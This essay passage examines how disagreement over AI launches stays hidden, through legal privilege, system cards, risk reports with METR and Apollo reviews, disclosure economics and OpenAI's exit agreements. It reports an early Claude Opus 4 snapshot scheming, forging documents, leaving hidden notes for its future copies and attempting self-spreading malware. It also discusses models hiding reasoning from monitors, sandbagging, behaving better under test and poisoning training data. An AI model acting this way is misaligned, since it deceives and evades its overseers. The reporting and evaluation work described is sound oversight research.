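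Differences in seniority make employees less willing to object, but managers can reduce this effect. Morrison, See and Pan ran a laboratory experiment and two surveys, one of healthcare workers and one across many industries. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don’t Speak Up* reports their main finding that employees who feel powerless are more likely to stay silent. IEDP's *Why Don’t Employees Speak-Up?* reports that the effect was much smaller when employees saw their supervisor as open to input. A leader who says "Let's get in line" can therefore discourage objections, even right after asking "What are your concerns?"

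MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* warns that many employees put a positive spin on their reports to senior management, and that executives often ignore the bad news that does reach them. The article draws on 14 earlier studies of project reporting, according to CBIA's *So How's the Project Going?* An employee who has seen executives ignore one warning has less reason to write the next one carefully.

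### When writing it down creates evidence

Companies also have a legal reason to prefer that staff don't write warnings down. If someone misuses the model with the leaky filter and the victims sue, they will often need to show that the company knew, or should have known, about the danger. An email sent four days before launch with "4 of 50" in it would be strong evidence, and the victims could obtain it through discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side can demand the other's internal documents. The email could also help the company if somebody had replied with a good reason to go ahead, but a lawyer advising staff in advance can't count on a good reply.

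Attorney-client privilege is the main exception to discovery. A court order in a case involving Google, available on Justia, gives the usual definition, which covers confidential communications between lawyers and clients made "for the purpose of giving legal advice". If the engineer asks a company lawyer whether launching with the faulty filter would break the law, the company can normally withhold that message. It can't use the privilege to withhold the test result, because the privilege covers what people tell their lawyers and not the underlying facts. The American Bar Association has also reminded its readers that staff can't make an ordinary email privileged by copying in a lawyer.

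In an antitrust case over Google's search business, the US Justice Department claimed that under a practice called "Communicate with Care", Google told staff to copy a lawyer into business emails, label them privileged and add a generic request for advice, the ABA Journal reported in *Google's 'privileged' email labeling, said to prevent lawsuit disclosure, was 'eyebrow raising'*. Often the lawyer never replied. One product manager, quoted by the American Bar Association, asked whether someone could "put a lawyer on this thread" to make it privileged.

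Google denied any scheme. In a March 2022 filing (Docket Alarm, 2022), it argued that a lawyer may have many reasons not to answer an email, that courts should judge privilege case by case, and that the government's approach would expose genuine requests for legal advice. The last point has some merit, because a company whose staff are afraid to ask its lawyers awkward questions will probably break the law more often.

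The judges criticised Google but didn't punish it. Judge Amit Mehta, who heard the search case, called its practice of sending "silent attorney" emails "eyebrow raising". According to the law firm Proskauer, Mehta concluded that the court had no inherent authority to sanction this conduct, which took place before the lawsuit, but ordered Google to re-review any of the emails it hadn't already rechecked. The dispute involved about 21,000 of them. In the main ruling in 2024, which Deccan Herald covered, Mehta again imposed no sanction, though he was "taken aback by the lengths to which Google goes" to avoid leaving a paper trail and found that it had trained employees "rather effectively, not to create 'bad' evidence".

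Judge Leonie Brinkema went further in April 2025, in a separate case about Google's advertising technology. In her opinion, available on FindLaw, she found that Google's employees and executives had "misused the attorney-client privilege". Walker, for example, had marked as privileged an email asking colleagues for their reactions to a newspaper article. Brinkema wrote that Google's conduct "may well be sanctionable", but she didn't need to decide whether it was, because the surviving evidence was enough to find Google liable.

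All of this evidence comes from antitrust cases about search and advertising. It shows how a large company can keep candid writing away from outsiders, but it doesn't show that Google or any other AI company has done this with objections to a model launch.

The same cases show that deleted chats make a dispute harder to reconstruct than mislabelled emails do. A judge can inspect an email with a false privilege label and order the company to hand it over. Google's internal chats were harder to recover because, until the company changed its policy in 2023, the system deleted them after 24 hours unless an employee switched the history on. Brinkema cited an executive who agreed with a subordinate that one topic was "too sensitive for email" and that they should use the disappearing chats instead. The habit seems to go back years. Edelman's *Revisiting Litigation Alleging Google Discovery Violations*,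 a critical account of the company's record, describes a 2008 memo in which Walker warned staff against putting frank ideas into documents that others might use against Google in court.

Advice like this may protect a company from lawsuits, but it also keeps information from the company's own leaders. If the engineer raises the filter problem only in a phone call, there will be no document for a court to demand later or for the chief executive to read before the launch.

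## What do system cards and risk reports say about disagreement?

A system card gives readers the company's conclusion about a model without the discussion that led to it. Outsiders would naturally look there for an objection, since the company publishes the card to explain how it tested the model and why the safeguards are good enough. But the company writes the card as a single author, after deciding to launch.

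A typical card covers the model's dangerous capabilities, its behaviour when people try to misuse it, its honesty and the safeguards around it. Outside evaluators may get a few paragraphs. If a card mentioned the leaky biology filter, it would probably state that the filter stopped 46 of 50 dangerous requests in testing and that the company judged its safeguards sufficient. A careful reader could guess what a critic inside the company might have argued, but couldn't tell whether anyone had argued it.

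Some internal assessments are written down but not made public. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4, which it launched in May 2025, had not crossed the autonomy threshold for ASL-4, a level in its safety framework that calls for stronger protections. Its Alignment Stress-Testing Team, a group of employees who look for flaws in the company's safety arguments, wrote a report on the evidence for that conclusion. Anthropic (2025) later disclosed that it had shared the report with METR but was leaving it out of its public account. The public therefore can't tell whether the team fully agreed with the conclusion.

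In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic called its assessment of the model's capabilities "difficult and subjective", a description it quotes in its *Sabotage Risk Report* for the model. People usually disagree about such questions, and a card that gives only one answer doesn't show how much they disagreed.

Companies have a decent reason to write system cards in a single voice. A customer or court that wants to hold a company to its statements needs to know which statements are the company's, and a card full of individual opinions would make that less clear. But a company can print someone else's disagreement alongside its own position, as Anthropic has done.

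### The advice against releasing an early Claude Opus 4

The clearest example of disagreement in a system card came from an outside evaluator. Before launching Claude Opus 4, Anthropic gave an early version saved during training to Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, or deceiving people in pursuit of their own goals. Apollo reported that in situations where deception was useful, the early version "schemes and deceives at such high rates that we advise against deploying" it, internally or externally. It forged legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself and tried to write self-spreading malware. These attempts would probably have failed in practice.

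Anthropic published this advice in the card in May 2025, along with its reply. Anthropic's own early tests had found similar behaviour. It attributed the problem at least partly to the snapshot's readiness to obey harmful instructions in the system prompt, and said it had since largely fixed this tendency. It released the finished model.

This passage meets all four tests of legibility. At launch, a reader could learn which decision Apollo objected to, what it advised, why, and what Anthropic did next. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this, particularly because it was bound to produce alarming headlines.

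Apollo is an outside evaluator, so its advice isn't internal safety dissent. The advice also concerned a version that Anthropic never sold. The harder question for a customer was whether the fix had worked, and the system card relied mainly on Anthropic's own tests to answer it. An Apollo assessment of the finished model would have been more useful than its assessment of the earlier version.

### A risk report with its critics attached

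Anthropic went further in October 2025, when it published two critical reviews with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), a long argument about the danger from Claude Opus 4. METR wrote one review, and Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team wrote the other. The four main authors signed the report, and Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger signed the internal review.

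The report was about sabotage, which Anthropic defined as "misaligned autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes". A model might, for example, quietly spoil safety research or plant a weakness in the company's code for a later model to exploit. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible, and rested much of its case on three claims:

1. Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially ones that require it to work alone for more than tens of minutes.
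2. On complex tasks, it can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks.
3. It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay stable from one interaction to the next.

The authors then judged the risk from each of nine specific pathways to catastrophe to be low. They didn't estimate the total risk because they thought nobody understood the pathways well enough for the team to agree on a number.

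METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) sets out precisely where its reviewers agreed. They accepted the overall conclusion, the claim about complex tasks and the low rating for every one of the nine pathways. They only "mostly" agreed with the claims about hidden reasoning and dangerous goals. They listed nine minor issues and three significant ones, and used "significant" for a problem that created real uncertainty about a claim without threatening the conclusion. They found nothing they considered critical. The significant issues were:

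- Opus 4 might pursue a bad goal without spelling it out in its chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. Staff who monitored that text would then see little sign of the goal.
- Opus 4 might learn to recognise a test without writing that it had done so, and behave better as a result. Anthropic's case leaned heavily on its alignment tests, so METR thought this cast "meaningful doubt" on the argument, though the model's limited abilities made it less worrying.
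- Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged the complexity of some kinds of sabotage, such as poisoning the training data of later models. If the company took no precautions, such sabotage could conceivably be within reach of existing systems.

Some of the minor issues were also sharp disagreements. Anthropic had argued that a scheming model would have little reason to hide its abilities, because a model that seems unreliable gets less access and so has fewer chances for sabotage. METR countered that a patient model might hide them to avoid attention, or to mislead researchers about how fast models were improving, while it waited for a better opportunity.

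The review process also caught a mistake. METR had sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that training had not penalised the model for what it wrote in its chain of thought. A model penalised for writing down bad intentions may learn to stop writing them down while still having them. Anthropic first indicated that any such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised the report. There is no sign of bad faith. Anthropic found the mistake because a reviewer with access asked a follow-up question.

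METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle over the risk report or the documents behind it, such as the Opus 4 system card. Anthropic answered that it had received no reports of noncompliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy related to sabotage risks. This is reassuring about rule-breaking, but the answer could be accurate even if several people had objected, because an employee who argued in a meeting that the system card was overconfident wouldn't have filed a report of noncompliance.

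Interviews might have shown whether staff disagreed. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers on Slack and let METR contact them and other employees privately. But by the time of publication, METR had managed to interview only one employee, whose account was broadly consistent with the company's answers. If one in ten of the relevant staff had held a different view, there would still have been a 90% chance that a single randomly chosen interviewee didn't hold it, and volunteers aren't a random sample.

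The internal reviewers had access to the same information as the authors and checked the report's facts. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, a speaker from the report team described the internal team as "basically writing a critique" and said it disputed some of the framing but agreed with the conclusion. Bowman and colleagues acknowledged that the reviewers in both reviews doubted some of the evidence and arguments. They largely agreed with the reviewers but didn't endorse every concern, and thought more time and discussion could have settled some of the differences. They chose to publish without waiting for a consensus.

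That was a good choice, though probably easier than it would have been before a launch. Opus 4 had been on sale for five months. Anthropic described the report as practice for future models, so its compliance with its own policy didn't depend on the outcome. Both sets of reviewers also accepted the level of risk. The pilot shows that a company can publish its employees' criticism of a safety argument under their own names. It is much weaker evidence that a company would publish advice to wait from the same people a week before a release.

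Even in this unusually open exercise, METR's published review doesn't show everything the reviewers first objected to. An earlier version contained 17 minor and 6 significant issues, compared with 9 minor and 3 significant issues in the published version. Anthropic had dealt with many of the original issues by then, which is the purpose of a review.

### What Anthropic kept in 2026

Anthropic turned the pilot into a regular practice. It published the first report under its new policy, *Risk Report* (2026), in February and said it expected to publish another every three to six months. A system card concentrates on one release, whereas these reports cover the safeguards and risks for everything the company runs, including models that only its staff use. Anthropic rated its risks in four categories, from "very low" to "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty", and concluded that continuing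 to develop and release models passed a cost-benefit test for society.

The report's title page names only the company, and its table of contents lists no internal review. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists an internal review of the report among the non-public evidence that Anthropic supplied. The same confidential document contained the questions from a staff survey about how employees used the model, and details of how Anthropic had followed up with respondents. In 2025 anyone could read what Anthropic's internal reviewers thought of its argument. This time Anthropic showed the internal review to METR but left it out of the report.

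The outside reviews became more informative in one respect, because readers can see what METR first criticised and what it still thought after Anthropic responded. This solves the pilot's problem of objections disappearing from view. METR (2026) assessed two versions of the sabotage report on Opus 4.6, dated February 11 and March 3, and published both assessments with an appendix on the differences. METR did the same in May for the February report's section on automated research, where the danger is that AI speeds up technical progress faster than people can manage.

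The misalignment section of the next report, Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), includes a review by Claude, the company's own model, but none by a staff team. Claude may be good at finding gaps in an argument, but Anthropic trained it, and the assessment is partly about models like it. It also can't replace an employee who knows what colleagues left out.

In other ways the August report was very frank. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that it included the higher rating for misalignment risk, which Anthropic attributed to cyberattacks by its models during internal tests. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz goes through several embarrassing disclosures, including that Anthropic had exposed its models' reasoning to grading pressure and had run unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. Anthropic was therefore willing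 to publish bad news, but admitting that agents ran unmonitored doesn't reveal who, if anyone, had objected to running them.

The table sorts Anthropic's published disagreements by what an outsider needs to know.

| Document | Who reviewed or objected | Subject | Reasons | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 system card, May 2025 | Apollo Research, from outside | Using an early snapshot | Published | Published: Anthropic changed the model before release |
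| Pilot sabotage risk report, October 2025 | METR, from outside, and an internal team | Parts of the argument, but not the level of risk | Published in both reviews | Partly published: Anthropic accepted many points and disputed others |
| February 2026 risk report, section on automated research | METR, from outside, and internal reviewers | The case that the risk was very low | METR's published; the internal review went to METR | METR reviewed the section again in the light of planned changes |
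| August 2026 risk report | METR, from outside | The strength of the evidence, and whether models had crossed a warning threshold | Published, but without some of the evidence | Still in dispute when METR published |

OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks don't require anyone to record dissenting views, so there may be no record of dissent to include in the companies' cards.

### What redaction does to a disagreement

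Anthropic says it redacts its risk reports because some details would help people misuse its models and others are commercially sensitive. It asks its reviewers to comment on whether the redactions are appropriate. METR thought those in the 2025 pilot were. They were fairly small, and Anthropic marked each one in the text. The only ones that affected METR's assessment concerned how much computing had gone into Opus 4 and how Opus 4 differed from Opus 4.1. In the February 2026 report, Anthropic redacted an entire appendix, including its title.

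The August report is a better test, because material withheld from the public version changed the reviewers' view. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed it for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, after reading Anthropic's internal version. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and the withheld examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

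Anyone who had read only the public report could therefore have been too optimistic about the monitoring, even if every redaction was justified. Suppose a monitor catches 8 of a model's 10 dangerous actions. The company describes the 8 successes and withholds the 2 failures, because they would show an attacker, or the model itself, what the monitor misses. The details most dangerous to publish are often about failures, so careful redaction tends to make a system look safer than it is.

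A reviewer can correct the impression if the company lets the reviewer speak. Anthropic could veto Jurkovic and colleagues' review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and METR made only small changes in response to its comments, none of which altered a conclusion. The terms were clearer for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which appeared on November 5. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and say whether any finding depended heavily on the hidden material. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with a statement of this kind.

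The November review also shows how doubt expressed in a private document can be left out of the public one. Anthropic treats a doubling of the pace of AI progress, relative to the pace before AI helped with the work, as a warning threshold. In August it told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called that figure more likely too high than too low, but added that it was "plausible" that the company had passed 2 overall. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

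Anthropic's public sentence may well have been true, since 1.97 is less than 2. The company also disclosed some uncertainty, telling readers that it was "less confident" in this assessment, as SiliconANGLE noted. But the public version left out how close the call was, which the private version had made clear. The team leader who turned "4 failures in 50" into "the filter stops 92%" did much the same thing.

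Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the evidence should be public because there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful models might try to undermine human control. This lack of settled methods is a serious problem for any system that relies on trusted reviewers. Investors can accept an auditor's opinion partly because accountants broadly agree on how to audit, but two competent evaluators of AI risk could read the same private file and reach different verdicts, and the public could not judge between them. An outside expert's review is therefore worth less in AI than in accounting, though this doesn't mean companies should publish every blind spot in their monitoring.

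### Criticism that arrives after the launch

OpenAI and Anthropic both published system cards with their November 2026 models, so customers didn't have to wait for them as they had with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Laws in California and the European Union now require some safety disclosures. Outside criticism still comes later. Anthropic planned from the start to publish its sabotage report on Opus 4.6 shortly after the launch, and METR's review followed on March 12. METR's two reviews of the August report came out 67 and 83 days after the report.

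The second of these covered the models that Anthropic had on July 15. Four days after it appeared, Anthropic launched Fable 5.2. A customer deciding that morning whether to switch had the company's card for the new model, but independent criticism only of the summer's models. A disagreement that takes three months to publish will usually be about a model the company is about to replace, though careful reviews take time and a rushed one might be worse than none.

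### Why companies rarely volunteer dissent

A simple reading of economic theory suggests that companies would disclose their disagreements voluntarily. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom studied sellers who know how good their product is and can prove it. In their models, buyers assume that a silent seller is hiding something, so silence hurts the seller as much as the bad news would.

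Suppose that customers value a launch at 100 if nobody at the company seriously dissented and at 40 if somebody did, and that a quarter of launches have serious dissent. (All these numbers are invented.) If every company stays silent, customers can't tell the launches apart and value each at the average:

0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 40 = 85.

A company with no dissent would like to prove it, because customers would then value its launch at 100 instead of 85. If every such company proved it, only companies with dissent would stay silent. Customers would realize this and value a silent launch at 40, so a company with dissent would lose nothing by admitting it.

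In a 1985 model by the accounting scholar Ronald Dye, investors don't know whether a manager has any information to disclose, and a manager who has none can't prove it. Managers with bad news can therefore keep quiet and pass for managers with no news.

Launch dissent fits this well. A company can prove that it ran a test by publishing the results, but it's very hard to prove that nobody objected in a meeting, a chat or a phone call. A company that had overruled three people could also write "no one objected", and outsiders couldn't easily catch the lie. Companies without dissent therefore stay silent, and a silent company's launch is still valued at 85. Admitting to serious dissent lowers that value to 40. Executives who believe in openness may still find it hard to give up more than half the value of a launch when their competitors say nothing.

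The same reasoning suggests which disagreements a company will publish. Suppose a company fixed the problem behind an objection and could show that it had, and customers valued the result at 95. Disclosure would then be worth 10 more than silence. Apollo's advice about Opus 4 seems to fit this case, since Anthropic could say that it had largely fixed the model before release. If companies mostly volunteer the disagreements that ended well, readers of system cards will think disagreements end well more often than they do.

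The model leaves out a lot. Many customers probably never think about internal dissent, in which case silence does the company no harm and disclosure might do little. A company may also accept a loss now to earn a reputation for honesty, which is a natural explanation for Anthropic's more embarrassing admissions in August. Employees and evaluators can also disclose things the company would prefer to keep quiet.

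An outside evaluator who could interview staff in confidence might give companies a way to prove that they had no serious dissent. METR's question about whistleblowing and its single interview in 2025 were a small step towards this. But the proof would have to become very common before it put much pressure on anyone else. If half the companies without dissent could provide it, the silent launches would be a mixture of the other half and those with dissent, worth

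(0.375 × 100 + 0.25 × 40) / 0.625 = 76.

A company that overruled an objection would still do better by saying nothing. Even if nine in ten companies without dissent could prove they had none, silence would be worth about 54, compared with 40 for admitting the objection.

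## What did exit agreements stop former employees from saying?

Former employees are well placed to tell outsiders about an objection that a system card leaves out, because they know what happened and the company can no longer fire them. But many have signed contracts that limit what they can say. A nondisparagement clause forbids criticising the company, even truthfully and without revealing secrets. A confidentiality clause forbids revealing non-public information, whether or not it is critical. The May 2024 scandal over OpenAI's exit agreements was mostly about nondisparagement, but confidentiality may matter more for dissent about launches.

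### How OpenAI got people to sign

That month the co-founder Ilya Sutskever and the alignment researcher Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, and Leike's first public explanation was just "I resigned." In Vox, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) reported one reason why people who left said so little. OpenAI's exit agreement barred them from ever criticising the company and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which was often worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign and said this meant giving up what would probably have been a huge sum.

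Five days later Vox published the documents. OpenAI told departing employees in a letter that they had to sign a release within 60 days "in order to retain such Units", its term for their equity. But in two cases the paperwork expired after seven days. When one person asked for another week to review it, OpenAI replied that it needed the signature within seven days. Another, who asked for two more weeks, was told that refusing to sign could affect their equity and that "we're just doing things by the book". A California employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

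When one former employee declined to sign and found a lawyer, OpenAI changed its threat and said he would be unable to sell his equity. OpenAI was a private company, so its staff could sell only when the company organised a sale, known as a tender offer. OpenAI could exclude someone from every sale, which would leave their equity worth very little while the ban lasted, and still truthfully say that it had never taken anyone's equity away. The founding documents of the company that held the equity gave OpenAI absolute discretion over who could take part in these sales. They also let it cut to zero the equity of anyone it dismissed.

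OpenAI first replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and never would. Piper's sources thought this was a change of policy. When asked whether it was, a spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality." The next day the chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for the provision and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

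Vox's documents made this harder to believe. Kwon had signed the letter with the 60-day deadline, and Altman had signed the founding documents in April 2023. The signatures don't prove what either of them knew, since executives sometimes sign things they haven't read closely. Fortune (2025) reported that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, later accused Altman in a court declaration of having "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew. Markov was working for Anthropic by then, and the declaration accompanied a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

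On May 23 the company backed down. In a message quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), it promised former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. OpenAI also dropped the nondisparagement clause from its standard exit paperwork and released former employees from it, unless OpenAI had also agreed not to criticise them. According to a copy of the memo seen by CNBC and quoted in *OpenAI Fallout*, the company wouldn't enforce its non-solicitation terms either. OpenAI was vaguer about future share sales. It told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked and that it didn't expect this to change, so former staff who still held equity had some reason to stay on good terms with the company.

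### Contented silence and bought silence

The ban on mentioning the agreement did as much damage as the ban on criticism, because it misled outsiders about what the silence meant.

In an invented example, 100 people leave a company, 50 of them have serious criticisms, and half of those critics would normally speak up. Outsiders who know that about half of critics speak can double the 25 they hear from and get the right answer, 50. If a secret agreement silences all but one critic, the same method leads them to conclude that only about 2 of the 100 were unhappy. If they knew about the agreement, they still wouldn't know what the critics thought, but they would realise that they could infer almost nothing from the silence.

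Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people signed the agreement. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, estimated that "over 500 people may have signed", based on an incomplete list of former staff and the reasonable guess that most people would sign with so much money at stake. Several people on the list then reported that they had never signed, and the post acknowledged that OpenAI might not have offered the agreement to everyone, so the true figure could be well below 500.

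The post also found only five people who had publicly reported their release, and raised the concern that OpenAI hadn't released many others. It proposed that everyone who was free to speak should say so, which would make everyone else's silence more informative. The idea came from "warrant canaries", notices in which some companies state that they have never received a secret government demand for customer data. A company that receives such a demand takes its notice down.

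One former employee replied that OpenAI's email had lifted the nondisparagement clause but left in force the ban on revealing that the clause had ever existed. This person said nothing in public until the company's HR department gave permission. Other people's emails went further and said that OpenAI didn't intend to enforce the agreement at all. Piper replied that she was "quite confident" the company had released people widely, because about half a dozen former employees she had spoken to earlier all told her they were free. People who had signed before 2019 sometimes had to ask to be released. Piper's account is fairly good evidence that a count of five was far too low, and that most people who had been released hadn't announced it.

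Some of the former employees on the list had gone on to evaluate AI models or work on AI policy for governments. The post argued that it was hard to trust them to judge OpenAI while they were legally obliged not to criticise it. Jacob Hilton, a former employee who had been bound by one of the agreements, replied that most of these jobs don't involve disparaging a company, and that some people may never have noticed the clause. Hilton is probably right about most individuals. But the public couldn't check, because the agreement that created the conflict of interest also prevented people from disclosing it.

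### Anthropic and the other developers

Anthropic had used similar clauses on a smaller scale, though it had never tied them to vested equity. In July 2024, after a public accusation, its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had included nondisparagement terms by default in its severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said that this routine use conflicted with Anthropic's mission and that the company had been removing the terms since June 1. He added that anyone who had signed the terms could disclose that, and that Anthropic wouldn't enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

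Severance pay gives a company much less leverage than vested equity. Someone who turns down severance loses a few weeks' or months' extra pay, while people leaving OpenAI stood to lose something they already owned. The two companies' agreements were more alike in their secrecy. McCandlish expressed regret that some of Anthropic's agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them, but a former employee replied that theirs had explicitly forbidden it. McCandlish then clarified that everyone was now free to talk about having signed, whatever the earlier terms, though Anthropic would keep to its mutual agreements.

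In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promises not to impose nondisparagement obligations that could discourage employees, job candidates or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns about the company. Any nondisparagement clause it does offer can't prevent people from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clause exists. This helps outsiders, who can now give a little more weight to the silence of someone who has left Anthropic.

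Very little is public about the exit terms at other developers. In the discussion of OpenAI's agreements, one person wrote that they had never been under any nondisparagement agreement, and that their only comparable obligation to Alphabet, Google's parent company, was a "way more normal and time-bounded" non-solicitation clause. One person's contract is weak evidence about what other employees signed. The lack of complaints about other companies is also weak evidence that their terms were less restrictive, because a secret clause that worked would prevent complaints.

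### What the law allows

OpenAI's agreement might not have survived in court. A lawyer writing in *Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees* thought it "completely unenforceable", because contract law generally doesn't let one side impose new terms on the other without promising something in return, but the lawyer hadn't seen the contracts or researched California law. Even an unenforceable agreement could still deter people from speaking. This one made signers who broke its terms liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur", and few people would risk a lawsuit on those terms to publish a blog post.

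US labour law gives some workers another defence. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) is the federal agency that protects employees' right to act together over their working conditions. In McLaren Macomb, a 2023 case about a hospital that had furloughed staff, it held that an employer breaks the law merely by offering a severance agreement with overly broad nondisparagement and confidentiality terms. According to Sidley's *U.S. Employers Need to Reconsider Use of Confidentiality and Nondisparagement Provisions* (2023), the Board objected partly because the hospital's nondisparagement clause had no time limit and protected more than the employer itself. OpenAI's clause had both features.

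OpenAI's terms might have failed even the more lenient test that McLaren replaced, because they threatened benefits that employees had already accrued. According to the Sixth Circuit's opinion in *NLRB v. McLaren Macomb*, an administrative judge originally approved the hospital's terms because they were voluntary and did not affect employees' "previously accrued benefits".

Even so, the McLaren rule fits launch dissent poorly. According to the law firm Thompson Coburn (2026), it protects the right of non-supervisory employees, with or without a union, to discuss working conditions such as pay and safety. The engineer with the leaking biology filter might qualify, but the head of safety almost certainly wouldn't. "Safety" here also means workplace safety. An objection that a model could help a stranger make a weapon concerns danger to the public, so the Board might not treat it as a complaint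 about working conditions.

The rule may not last much longer either:

- In February 2025 the Board's acting general counsel withdrew the memo that had told its staff how to apply McLaren. Venable's *Will the NLRB Revisit McLaren Macomb?* (2026) notes that such memos aren't binding, and that an administrative judge still applied the ruling in May 2026.
- In April 2026 the Board itself applied McLaren. Franczek's *NLRB Maintains McLaren Severance Agreement Standard for Now* (2026) explains that it lacked the three-member majority it traditionally needs to overturn a precedent.
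- In August the Senate confirmed a third Republican member, according to Law360's *Confirmations To Labor Board Set Up Policy Shift*. The same month, Foley's *A New NLRB Roadmap for Reversing McLaren Macomb* (2026) reported that the general counsel, Crystal Carey, had asked the Board to overrule McLaren in a pending case.
- In September the new majority overturned its first precedent, but Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts* shows that this one concerned how employers may discipline workers who lose their temper.

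McLaren therefore appears to stand for now, with a majority in place that could reverse it.

California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, limits these clauses. Since 2022, an employer there can't use an exit agreement to stop someone from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace, and must give the person at least five business days to consult a lawyer. OpenAI's seven-day deadline would normally have met that requirement, which suggests the requirement is modest. The bigger gap is that the law covers only disclosures of unlawful acts, and launching a model with a weak filter may be reckless without breaking any law. Newer whistleblower statutes written for AI companies go somewhat further.

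The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) prohibits anyone from impeding people who want to report possible securities violations to it, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's agreements. They alleged that OpenAI had made staff give up their right to whistleblower rewards and seek the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. OpenAI responded that its whistleblower policy protected the right to make such disclosures, and that it had already removed the nondisparagement terms.

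The complaint was plausible on its face. In 2023 the SEC had fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 over exit agreements that made people waive whistleblower rewards, so being private didn't exempt OpenAI from the rule. No public enforcement action against OpenAI appears to have followed, though the SEC doesn't usually reveal whether it is investigating. A finding against the company would have helped employees who objected to a launch only slightly. A safety filter that fails becomes a securities matter if the company misleads investors about it, and the rule protects reports to the SEC rather than to newspapers.

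### What people said once they were free

OpenAI's retreat from its nondisparagement clause is a rough test of whether the clause was the main thing keeping dissent about launches from the public. If it was, many former employees should have started describing particular launches once they were free to criticise the company.

Former staff did begin speaking publicly, but mostly in general terms. Several of them, including Kokotajlo, did so in June 2024 alongside the open letter on the right to warn. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* quotes their main claims that OpenAI put profits and growth first, was "recklessly racing" to build artificial general intelligence, and had used hardball tactics to keep people quiet. In April 2025 twelve former employees asked to file a brief in Musk's lawsuit, which Fortune describes as accusing OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit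 roots. Neither the claims nor the brief's central accusation concerned the release of a particular model.

There was at least one exception. Kokotajlo told the New York Times in June 2024 that Microsoft had tested a version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022, apparently with an unreleased version of GPT-4, without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. His account identified a decision and an objection to it, but it came out more than a year after GPT-4's launch, and he had been told about the missing approval.

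Confidentiality clauses would explain this pattern well, because OpenAI didn't lift them. The table shows how the two kinds of clause would typically apply to statements the engineer with the biology filter might make after leaving the company.

| Statement | Nondisparagement clause | Confidentiality clause |
|---|---|---|
| "The company is reckless about safety." | Forbids it | Usually allows it |
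| "The published system card is unconvincing." | Forbids it | Usually allows it |
| "The filter let through 4 of 50 dangerous requests, and I asked for a week to fix it." | Forbids it | Forbids it |
| "The filter stopped all 50 dangerous requests." | Allows it | Forbids it |

Removing the nondisparagement clause frees the engineer to make the first two statements. The confidentiality clause still prohibits the third, which is the only one that would make the dissent legible. Outsiders almost always need test results, internal messages or accounts of meetings to follow such a dispute, and confidentiality clauses cover these.

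Beth Barnes, who signed OpenAI's agreement and went on to lead research at METR, gave a similar account in the LessWrong discussion. She couldn't recall the financial penalties ever affecting her decisions, and had assumed that the nondisparagement clause didn't cover reasonable, factual criticism. But she wrote that she and many other researchers had felt unable to share honest criticism of AI companies beyond a small circle. She listed confidentiality agreements first among the biggest reasons, since they would prohibit "any criticism based on something you observed internally". She thought the nondisparagement clause mattered only for criticism based on public information.

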